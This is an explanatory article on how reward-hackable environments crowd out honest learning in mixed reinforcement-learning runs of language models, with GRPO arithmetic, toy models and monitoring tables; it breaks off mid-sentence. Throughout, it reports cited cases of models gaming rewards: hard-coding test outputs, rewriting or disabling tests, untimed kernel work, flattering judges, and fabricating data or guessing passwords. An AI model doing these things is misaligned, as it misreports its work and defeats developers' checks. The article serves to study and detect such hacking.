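# How exploitable environments can crowd out honest learning in mixed reinforcement learning

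## How one model is trained on many environments at once

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned from a great deal of text, to improve skills whose results a machine can score, such as solving mathematics problems, writing software, searching the web and operating a computer. Each skill needs tasks and a way of scoring attempts at them, which together make up an environment. The scorer may be a program, such as a set of software tests, or a judge, which is usually another language model.

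Developers who want a general model often put many environments into the same training run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, describes a single stage that covered software engineering, office work, search, mathematics, safety, chat and several other areas. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes tens of thousands of environments in more than 20 domains, trained jointly within each batch. Other developers train a specialist model for each domain and then teach one model to imitate them all. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list several recent systems trained this way, but argue for direct mixing instead.

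In a mixed run, every environment changes the same weights. Some environments give full reward to attempts that cheat, and including a few of them may slow or spoil the model's learning from the others.

### One training step

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a training mixture of about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tasks in which the model uses workplace tools, and 15% tasks that require output in a fixed structure. The batch size is 128, and the model writes 16 responses to each prompt. If the batch size counts prompts rather than responses, an average step includes about 70 multiple-choice questions, 38 tool tasks and 19 structured-output tasks.

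The model then makes its 16 attempts at each prompt. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, whether it is a single paragraph or several hours of commands and replies. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the 16 rollouts differ, and some may succeed while others fail.

Each rollout goes to its own environment's scorer, which returns a numerical reward. In *CogEvol* (2026), where one model learns to make slides and web pages in equal parts, code called a router sends each rollout to the matching scorer. If there is no match, the router raises an error, because a reward of zero would look like a failed attempt.

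The training code next turns each rollout's reward into an advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than some baseline. The advantage sets how strongly the update will reinforce that rollout. The code then averages the contributions of all the rollouts from all the environments into one change to the weights, and the next batch begins. The multi-environment stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* took about 70 such steps.

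Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write down what this procedure tries to maximise. With $D$ domains, a sampling weight $w_d$ for each (the weights add up to 1), and a scorer $R_d$ for each, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_d,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_d(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a rollout and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, treated as a probability distribution over text. The expression adds up the average reward in each domain, weighted by how often the developer samples that domain. It can therefore rise through a large gain in one domain while another stagnates.

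### From rewards to an update

The standard way to climb this objective is a policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the form on which most current algorithms build:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

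Here $a_t$ is the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produced at position $t$, $s_t$ is all the text before it, and $\eta$ is the step size. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient of the log-probability makes this token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ multiplies that gradient, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

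The baseline inside the advantage is there to cut noise. As long as it does not depend on the attempt itself, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same prompt with one another. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

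$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the rollout gets this same value.

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. Dividing these deviations by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gives +1.5 and −0.5.) The update makes every token of the successful rollout more likely, including any that had nothing to do with the success, and every token of the three failures less likely.

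The division removes the scale of the rewards, so only their pattern matters. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 also give +1.73 and −0.58, ignoring the tiny constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero. A scorer that slightly favours one kind of answer can therefore affect training as strongly as one that separates right answers from wrong ones.

If all four rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is called a silent group, and it occurs when all the rollouts fail or all succeed. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that tasks differ widely in how often they produce silent groups, so a task's contribution to training can be far from the share of prompts the developer gave it.

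The full GRPO objective adds two safeguards:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once this ratio has moved more than a small margin $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* set that penalty to zero, and Lambert notes that many recent training codebases leave it out.

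When the rollouts come from the current weights and the developer takes one gradient step per batch, the ratio is 1 and clipping never acts. Without the penalty, the change to the weights for a batch of $B$ prompts is then proportional to

$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_{b,i}}{|y_{b,i}|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{b,i}\mid x_b).$$

The environment determines which scorer runs, but this sum uses only the resulting advantages, not the environment's name. Each rollout is compared only with others in its prompt's group, which is why *CogEvol* could mix two scorers with different scales without comparing a slide's score with a web page's. The sum, however, runs across all groups. An environment's update share is the fraction of a step's total learning signal that comes from it. This share depends on how many prompts the environment has in the batch, how many of its groups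 are silent, how large its gradients are, and how rollouts are normalized by length. *DeepSeekMath* divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's own length, as above, while Yu and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives long rollouts more weight than short ones.

### What an exploit is

A reward stands in for something the developer wants. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) gives the usual examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) stands in for working code. An exploit, also called a reward hack, is behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. An environment is exploitable if it has at least one exploit and clean if it has none.

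Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the n-th prime number, and the tests check only that the first prime is 2, the fifth is 11 and the tenth is 29. A program that hard-codes those three answers passes, but it can't return the sixth prime. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training environment of 103 programming problems in which a model can score this way, by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs directly, or by ending the program before any test has run.

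In the other standard example, a judge scores replies to a user who asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The judge gives higher scores to replies that sound warm and encouraging, so praise scores 1 and an accurate list of the plan's problems scores 0. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) counts flattery by some OpenAI chat models as reward hacking. The MIRI report also describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona. It scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins unusually often.

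In both examples, the scorer inspects a result that the model can reach without doing the intended work. According to *Signed RL Environments* (2026), computing a reward from the end state of an attempt works if doing the task is the only way to reach that state.

The GRPO formula can't correct for a failure of that condition, because it treats a reward of 1 from an exploit the same as a reward of 1 from a solution. If the single success in the group above was the three-line program, its tokens get an advantage of +1.73, and three honest attempts that came close to a real prime-finding function get −0.58 each. If one rollout cheats, one solves the task and two fail, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update then reinforces the exploit and the solution equally, though in different directions in weight space. The problems in *Shallow Beliefs* are worse because their tests are deliberately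 wrong. A correct program fails, and the update makes it less likely whenever an exploit in the same group succeeds.

An exploit has this effect only once it appears in a rollout. Until then, the exploitable environment trains the model just as a clean one would. Even a small chance of finding the exploit can be enough, though, because each success makes the next more likely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of coding exploits, describes reinforcement learning as able to find initially rare exploits and amplify them quickly.

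### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Imagine a run that mixes an exploitable coding environment with a clean mathematics environment. Three different things could go wrong.

The model may earn more coding reward by returning the expected outputs, without getting better at writing working functions. Honest learning here means improvement at the intended task. Researchers can measure it with a check that the exploit cannot pass, such as a large set of tests that the model never sees.

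The model may learn mathematics more slowly than it should, even though the mathematics environment can't be exploited. This would happen if the coding exploit reduced the effect of the mathematics prompts, either by taking up too much of each update or by moving the shared weights in an unhelpful direction.

Or the model may start trying to cheat at mathematics, because it has learned in another environment to look for the expected answer instead of working it out. Doing this earns no reward in the mathematics environment.

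Only the loss of honest learning, whether in coding or in mathematics, is starvation. More exactly, let $H_k(t)$ be honest performance on environment $k$ after $t$ training steps. Compare the run with a control run, identical except that someone has closed the exploits:

$$S_k(t)=H_k^{\text{closed}}(t)-H_k^{\text{open}}(t).$$

Environment $k$ is starved if $S_k(t)$ exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. A spreading habit of cheating is a separate harm, because a model might pick up the habit and still learn mathematics at full speed, or learn more slowly without picking it up. The habit could also cause some starvation if the model wastes enough rollouts on clean tasks trying to cheat, but that effect needs its own measurement.

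The control run has to close the exploits but keep the environment. Removing the environment would free its share of the batch, and the other tasks might improve for that reason alone. Mixed training can also hurt performance when there are no exploits. Ramesh and colleagues report that when ordinary GRPO is used on several reasoning tasks, some often dominate while others stagnate. In *CogEvol*, a model trained jointly on slides and web pages scored 59.0 on web pages, compared with 61.7 when it trained on the two in sequence. The paper attributes the difference to each task's gradient being halved. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* likewise reports that adding environments dilutes the signal for each domain. These effects are not starvation in the sense above, because exploits do not cause them.

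*Shallow Beliefs* used the right kind of control, a version of its coding environment with the loopholes patched, and repeated each condition four or five times. But it trained on only that one environment, so it couldn't test whether learning on other, clean tasks slowed. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of exploitable environments in a mixed suite and tracked how fast the model then learned the clean ones. The argument that exploitable environments crowd out learning on clean tasks therefore has to rest on arithmetic and on measurements from ordinary multi-task training.

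### Why the question is a practical one

Current statements suggest that developers cannot find and fix every exploitable environment before training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing environments by spring 2026 faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for faults that included broken tasks, misconfiguration and reward hacking. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic says that some flawed environments still get past its checks. It also had enough known cases to deliberately train a model on 80 of them. In a September 2026 assessment of security incidents, Anthropic described renewed efforts to fix and remove environments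 that encourage misbehaviour. It also described computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, which led the model to try fabricating data and guessing passwords. In a Google Research study, Deng and colleagues expect repairs to get harder as environments become more complex and realistic. They assume that some loopholes will remain, and ask how long a training run can go before cheating takes over.

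## How an exploitable environment can take learning away from the others

An exploit changes how much its environment contributes to each update. It also competes with honest attempts inside that environment, and it can disrupt learning in the clean environments because all the environments share one set of weights, one learning rate and one limit on the size of an update.

### An environment's share of the advantage

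Take a scorer that gives either 1 or 0, and let $p$ be the model's chance of earning the 1 on a given prompt. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group succeed. If the training code only subtracts the group's mean, each success has an advantage of $1-k/G$ and each failure has $-k/G$. The average size of these advantages, ignoring their signs, is

$$\frac1G\left[k\Big(1-\frac kG\Big)+(G-k)\,\frac kG\right]=2\,\frac kG\Big(1-\frac kG\Big).$$

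Over many groups, the absolute advantage averages $2p(1-p)(1-1/G)$. It is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at $p=0.5$. A prompt that the model solves half the time produces almost 13 times as much absolute advantage as one it solves 2% of the time.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which for 0/1 rewards is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The average size of the advantages is then $2\sigma$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update itself follows the same pattern. In the first gradient step after sampling, one prompt contributes exactly

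$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the successful rollouts and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the failures. Without the division, $\sigma^2$ replaces $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is never more than one half, squaring it shrinks the contribution of lopsided groups the most. GRPO's division therefore narrows the gap between a prompt the model rarely solves and one it solves half the time, but the half-solved prompt still contributes more.

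A hypothetical suite has ten environments with equal numbers of prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. Nine are clean and hard, and the model succeeds on 2% of attempts at each prompt. The tenth is just as hard but has an exploit. The table shows the tenth environment's share of total absolute advantage as the exploit spreads and that environment's success rate rises.

| Success rate in the exploitable environment | Share, subtracting the mean only | Share, with GRPO's division | Silent groups in that environment |
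|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 72% |
| 10% | 34% | 29% | 19% |
| 50% | 59% | 43% | almost none |
| 90% | 34% | 29% | 19% |
| 99% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 85% |

The 59% is $0.25/(0.25+9\times0.0196)$, because the common factors cancel. For GRPO, averaging $2\sigma$ over the possible numbers of successes gives 0.967 at a success rate of 50% and 0.141 at 2%. The corresponding share is $0.967/(0.967+9\times0.141)$, or about 43%. With extremely large groups, it would be only 28%. Sixteen attempts at a 2% task usually include no success, so small groups reduce the clean environments' share further.

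Two assumptions in this arithmetic matter. The first is that every prompt has the same success rate, $p$. If the model always solves half of an environment's prompts and never solves the other half, the average is also 50%, but no group provides a learning signal because all the attempts within it get the same reward. Exploits probably fit this assumption better than honest skills do, since one trick, such as ending a program before its tests run, can work on many problems.

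The second assumption is that an environment's share of the advantage approximates its share of the update. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that absolute advantage tracks gradient size within a task but not across tasks. An environment with 43% of the advantage could therefore account for much more or much less than 43% of the update.

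### When the share falls again

With 0/1 rewards, the exploitable environment's extra share of the learning signal is temporary, because it shrinks once the exploit works nearly every time. A group gives no signal when all $G$ attempts get the same reward. At success rate $p$, the chance of this is $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which is 85% for $p=0.99$ and $G=16$. Above a success rate of 98%, the environment's share falls below the one-tenth it started with.

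The few groups that still produce a gradient may push the model in the wrong direction. When 99% of rollouts are rewarded, most of these groups contain 15 successes and one failure. GRPO gives the failure an advantage of about −3.87 and each success about +0.26. If the failure was an honest attempt, the update makes honest attempts less likely.

Silent groups are common in ordinary training too. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems for which another group had recorded a small model's success rate over 64 attempts. They calculated that about 32% of groups of 16 would be silent, and sampling the recorded attempts directly gave 30%. In a simulation with 6,000 very simple artificial prompts, the silent fraction rose towards one as the simulated learner mastered them. The formula uses only the rewards, so mastering an exploit silences groups in the same way as mastering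 the task.

Measured exploits do not always get that far, though. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can write a correct expression, or it can cheat by editing the test file or the problem itself. The researchers first fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 demonstrations, about 1.2% of which showed cheating, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Afterward, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token, but on 85% when it sampled tokens at random, as models do in training.

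If the other 15% of attempts failed, only about 7% of groups of 16 would give no learning signal. In the ten-environment suite, an environment with an 85% success rate would still have 34% of the absolute advantage under GRPO, and 42% without the division by the standard deviation. A smaller model settled at a cheating rate of about 60%. If most of its other attempts failed, such an environment could keep a large share of the absolute advantage indefinitely.

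Once the exploit saturates, the environment still uses a tenth of the rollouts, and the model learns nothing from most of them. Closing the exploit would restore the honest learning these rollouts should have produced, including anything that helps on the other tasks, but it would not give the clean environments more rollouts. Dropping the environment would give each of the other nine about 11% more, which could help with hard tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that some hard coding problems need hundreds or even thousands of training steps each, and that a large mixed pool makes it less likely that training will repeatedly sample and solve any one of them.

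### When it stays high

Graded scores can keep an exploit's share of the learning high. Several projects train models to write kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, and reward the models for how fast the kernels run. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a benchmark that timed only the chip's main queue of work. In an early version of the training, 82 of 250 generated kernels moved work onto other queues, which were not timed, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold.

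Suppose the exploitable environment in the suite used the measured speedup directly as its reward. If one rollout in a group scored 18 and the other fifteen scored 1, and the code subtracted only the mean, that environment would have about 86% of the suite's absolute advantage. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale and lowers the share to about 28%. But this also means the share need not shrink as the scores get closer together. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the environment has about 39% however narrow the curve becomes. Its groups stop contributing advantage only when all their scores are equal.

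A cap on the score makes such ties possible. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) rewards a speedup of $s$ with

$$\min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\;1.5\big),$$

in addition to fixed rewards for code that compiles and gives correct results. The speed bonus stops growing at a fourfold speedup, so an apparent 18-fold speedup earns no more than that. The paper explains the cap as protection against noisy timings, but it limits timing exploits in the same way.

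Judges that score against a rubric, or list of criteria, usually give graded scores as well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced exploits of judges that favoured certain wording or self-praising answers. After the exploitation began, the training score kept rising while a clean score levelled off or fell.

New exploits can also prolong the effect. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds found in one project, including kernels that the program defines but never runs and kernels whose results it ignores. If the model already gets full reward on every attempt in a 0/1 environment, a second exploit on the same prompts adds no reward. But if the developer closes the first exploit and the model finds the second, the success rate passes through the middle of its range again. In a large suite,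 different environments could reach that stage at different times, so that at least one nearly always has an inflated share.

It is hard to predict when hacking will take over. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts exploit. If honest successes are rare, the environment's share also peaks at roughly this point. Models that exploited more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. The onset came earlier with more rollouts per prompt, which fits the fact that larger groups are more likely to include a rare exploit. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% per rollout appears in 1.6% of groups of 16, but in 6.2% of groups of 64.

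### Competition inside the exploitable environment

The exploit also competes with honest attempts at its own task. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model in which a policy chooses between failing, making an honest attempt and exploiting. The honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve 80% of the tasks, while the exploit always earns 1. With a reward of 0 for failing, each option's logit (the number that determines its probability) moves in proportion to

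$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the option's current probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward over all three options. The update therefore favours options that are already common as well as those with high rewards. Three example points illustrate this effect.

| Fail | Honest | Exploit | Average reward | Push on honest | Push on exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.084 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
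| 2% | 85% | 13% | 0.81 | −0.009 | +0.025 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.90 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

At the first point, the exploit earns more reward, but the honest attempt is four times as common, so the honest attempt's logit rises about three times as fast. The average reward also rises. Once it passes 0.8, an honest attempt earns less than average, so the update lowers its logit even though it still succeeds four times out of five. The probability of an honest attempt peaks slightly earlier because the three probabilities must add up to 1. In this model, the exploit always becomes dominant if training continues for long enough.

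Geodesic also simulated updates from small random samples. In some runs, the policy happened to sample the exploit early and so learned to exploit, even though the exact calculation from the same starting point first leads to honest solving. The post states that these results don't prove anything about language models. Geodesic's model also has only one task, so it can't show any effect on other environments.

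In a real GRPO run, the pressure would come mainly from tasks the model cannot yet solve. On a solvable prompt, an honest solution and an exploit both earn 1. On the remaining fifth of prompts, every honest attempt fails, and only the exploit has a positive advantage. *Kevin* (2025), another project on kernels, describes this situation. When a small model failed to write correct kernels, copies of the reference program were probably the only rewarded attempts, and normalizing the advantages reinforced them disproportionately. In a group of 16, a single rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 under GRPO, compared with +0.94 if the code subtracts only the mean.

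The toy model also gives a rough rule for when honest attempts lose. If they earn $h$ on average, the update pushes them down once

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{exploit}}}{\pi_{\text{fail}}}>\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

Exploits have to be four times as common as failures when $h=0.8$, but only a quarter as common when $h=0.2$. Harder tasks should therefore reach this threshold sooner.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their code. For about the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests but mostly failed, because the rewritten tests still contained checks that their own solutions could not pass. They then switched to solving the problems honestly. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed, and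 this became their main strategy. The pattern held in five repeated runs for each model.

Two changes to the experiment suggest that a shortage of honest reward causes the exploiting. On easier problems, the stronger model kept solving honestly and never returned to the exploit, although the weaker one did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Lower limits made the exploit take over sooner in both models. This directly measures the link between honest signal and exploiting, at least within one environment. It also suggests that anything else in a mixed run that weakens honest learning on an exploitable task could make the exploit take over sooner.

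In *Countdown-Code*, some models began cheating after their true success rate levelled off, while others switched from correct solutions to cheating. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that cheating competes with real problem-solving rather than adding to it. But six of the eight unmodified models they tried never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and improved at the real task despite the loophole.

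### Clipping, the learning rate and the batch

So far, the exploit has reduced only the clean environments' share of the total update. The update is a sum, so if the training code applied it unchanged, a large contribution from the exploit would not change the other contributions. Some further mechanism is needed for that large contribution to shrink the steps from the other environments.

One candidate is gradient clipping, which is separate from the ratio clipping inside GRPO's objective. The training code measures the length of the combined gradient $g$ and, if it exceeds a cap $c$, shrinks the whole gradient to that length:

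$$g\leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

Every environment's contribution shrinks by the same factor, whichever environment caused the excess.

This example assumes that each gradient in the ten-environment suite has a length equal to its environment's average $\sigma$, that the ten gradients are perpendicular, and that there is no sampling noise. Before the exploit spreads, each gradient has a length of 0.071 and their combined length is 0.223, which the developer sets as the clipping cap. When the exploit works half the time, its gradient has a length of 0.484 and the combined length is 0.528, so clipping shrinks every contribution to 42% of its size. Without GRPO's division, clipping would shrink every contribution to 24%. When the exploit works 99% of the time, the combined gradient fits under the cap again, so the clean environments return to their full learning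 speed.

This would be starvation in the strict sense, since closing the exploit would prevent it. The loss would also be limited. If the exploit took 50 steps to spread, GRPO's clean environments would lose at most about 29 steps' worth of progress. They would lose nothing if the gradient never reached the cap. These estimates are only arithmetic, and the real loss depends on how large the gradients are and how well they align.

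Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, has a related effect. It divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. A burst of large gradients from the exploit would therefore shrink the clean environments' steps on the same weights until the average came down.

A shared learning rate poses a similar problem. Wu and colleagues trained models on several ordinary tasks and found that one task's gradients could be up to 5.7 times as long as another's, which they point out is effectively the same as training that task at a learning rate 5.7 times as high. If the developer lowers the rate to keep that task stable, the others learn too slowly. Wu and colleagues measured the gradient sizes, but the slower learning is inferred from them, and the experiment included no exploits. A fixed learning rate low enough to keep training stable during the hours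 or weeks when an exploit is spreading would also stay low after the exploit stopped producing gradients.

Training code that refills the batch can also take learning away from the other environments. DAPO, for example, discards silent groups and samples new prompts until every group in the batch carries a signal. Ramesh and colleagues warn that this fills the batch with tasks that rarely produce silent groups. In the suite, 28% of the clean groups survive the filter, compared with almost all of the exploitable environment's groups when the exploit works half the time. That environment then fills 29% of the batch instead of 10%, and the clean environments have about a fifth fewer groups in each update than they would with the exploit closed. This happens even without gradient clipping. Once the exploit works 99% of the time, the filter removes most of the exploitable environment's groups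 and the clean environments have slightly more places than in the control run, though generating the discarded rollouts still takes time and money.

### Less variety in the model's attempts

When a model has a 2% success rate on a clean task, learning that task depends on the model trying different things. Training on another environment could make its attempts more alike and lower that rate. If the rate drops to 1%, the share of groups of 16 attempts that contain any success drops from 28% to 15%, and learning slows accordingly.

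Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write down how learning from one answer affects another. After a small update on rollout $y$ to prompt $x$, the log-probability of an answer $y'$ to a different prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing the first answer also makes the second more likely. If they point in opposing directions, it makes the second less likely. Perpendicular gradients have no effect on each other.

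They then trained three small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose, but correct answers that the original models could give to other problems gradually became less likely. On the Minerva benchmark, one model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 17% to 24%, while its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell from 71% to 65%. Before training, this model solved some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in prose. Prose worked better on the training problems, so it became the main approach everywhere, including on Minerva, where code had worked better at first. GRPO's ratio clipping limited changes within the training batch, but changes to answers outside the batch kept growing.

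That experiment had no exploits, but it suggests that an exploit could crowd out approaches the clean tasks still need, because it is an unusually reliable way to earn reward. In *Countdown-Code*, the model that cheated most disabled the check in the test file in more than 99.9% of its exploits. This shows how narrow behaviour can become inside the exploitable environment, but not that behaviour in other environments becomes less varied.

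### Ray interference

The idea that one task can block another in reinforcement learning predates this kind of language-model training. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described learners that improve at one task while the others stall, then sit on a long plateau before starting on the next. This effect requires that progress on one task undo progress on another, and that a learner that performs badly also learn slowly. Training a language model on its own rollouts meets the second condition, because a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to reinforce.

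Their smallest example has two tasks, each with two possible actions. The learner has separate weights for each task, plus one shared weight that favours the first action, which is right for one task and wrong for the other. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the success rates, and $u_i=J_i(1-J_i)$, learning follows

$$\dot J_1=2u_1^2-u_1u_2,\qquad \dot J_2=2u_2^2-u_1u_2,$$

where the dot means the rate of change. The first term is what a task gains from its own gradient and the second is what it loses to the other task. $J_1$ falls whenever $u_2$ is more than twice $u_1$.

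Suppose the first task is clean, with a success rate of 2%, and the second is exploitable. The clean task starts to get worse once the exploit's success rate passes about 4%. According to the equations, the clean task's rate falls from 2% to less than 0.2% while the exploit's climbs from 5% to 95%. The share of groups of 16 that contain any success would fall from more than one in four to about one in 40. Even if the exploit then stopped interfering at once, the clean task would take more than ten times as long to get back to 2% as the exploit took to rise.

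So in this toy model, a temporary burst does lasting damage. Gradient clipping delays the clean tasks by some steps, but here their performance falls and they have to recover from a point where learning is slowest. The result depends heavily on how strongly the tasks conflict. The shared weight fixes the cosine between the two gradients at −0.5, but a real exploit and a real clean task may conflict much less or even help each other. The equations also describe plain policy gradients with unlimited samples, not GRPO.

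Schaul and colleagues found that the same two-task problem had no plateaus when they trained the learner on correct answers instead of its own attempts. Plateaus were also less common when the tasks shared no weights. With eight conflicting tasks, each plateau lasted much longer than the one before. They noted that some systems trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus, perhaps because the tasks help each other more than they interfere.

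*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the effect in a language model. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, each of which the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Adding 256 easier problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time, sped up early progress on the hard ones, but progress soon levelled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. When the added problems were ones the model solved about 60% of the time, it ended up solving even fewer of the hard problems.

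They also reduced the experiment to one hard problem and one easy one. When the two were unrelated, the model quickly mastered the easy problem but learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone. A closely related easy problem did less harm. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, so difficulty alone cannot explain why one did more harm than the other. The result fits the idea that unrelated tasks interfere more.

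An exploit makes a hard environment easy, and the skill learned from it may have little in common with the clean tasks. This resembles the more harmful of the two pairings. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the easy problems in *POPE* were legitimate math problems and stayed in the mixture throughout.

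## Measuring whether honest tasks are losing out

Exploits raise the training reward, so an exploitable environment's reward curve can look healthy even after honest learning has stopped. A clean environment's curve can't show how much faster it would have risen in a different mixture. A developer who suspects that honest tasks are losing out therefore has to log other metrics besides reward, separately for each environment.

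| What to log | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts, before and after filtering | One environment gains places in the batch as its reward rises | The model now solves about half of its tasks honestly |
| Silent groups, split into all-failed and all-rewarded | A quick shift from mostly failed to mostly rewarded | The model learned a real skill quickly |
| Gradient length | A jump in one environment, while the combined gradient starts to exceed the clipping cap | Noise, or a change in the tasks |
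| Angle to the other environments' gradients | A clean environment's gradient keeps pointing against the exploitable one's | Ordinary conflict between two skills |
| Training reward | A late, steep rise | A real breakthrough |
| Honest score | Flat or falling while training reward rises | The check rejects some correct answers |

None of these signs proves starvation, but they are stronger evidence when they appear together. A control run would be justified if, within the same few dozen steps, one environment's reward jumps while its honest score stays flat, clipping begins, and learning slows in the clean environments.

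### Gradient length

Wu and colleagues measured how much gradient lengths differ between ordinary tasks. They used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on two suites of tasks. One covered four domains: contest programming, Countdown (reaching a target number by combining given ones), MATH problems, and FinQA (financial questions about tables and text). The other had three sets of mathematics problems: DeepScaleR, the somewhat easier MATH, and basic arithmetic. Every batch sampled the tasks with equal probability, so dataset sizes could not skew the result.

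In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the MATH gradient. Within the mathematics suite, the squared length of the arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the other tasks. The other two models showed similar imbalances.

Such differences in gradient size would be reasonable if the model were also learning fastest on the tasks with large gradients. To check, Wu and colleagues defined the learning gain at a given step as the average reward over the next $s$ steps minus the average over the previous $s$. They set $s$ to 75 for the four domains and 25 for mathematics. Programming had the largest gradients throughout training but one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic kept the largest gradients in its suite but had the smallest gain in the second half of training.

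They also tried sampling tasks according to gradient length. Task $i$ got the probability

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\lVert g_i\rVert/\eta)}{\sum_j\exp(\lVert g_j\rVert/\eta)},$$

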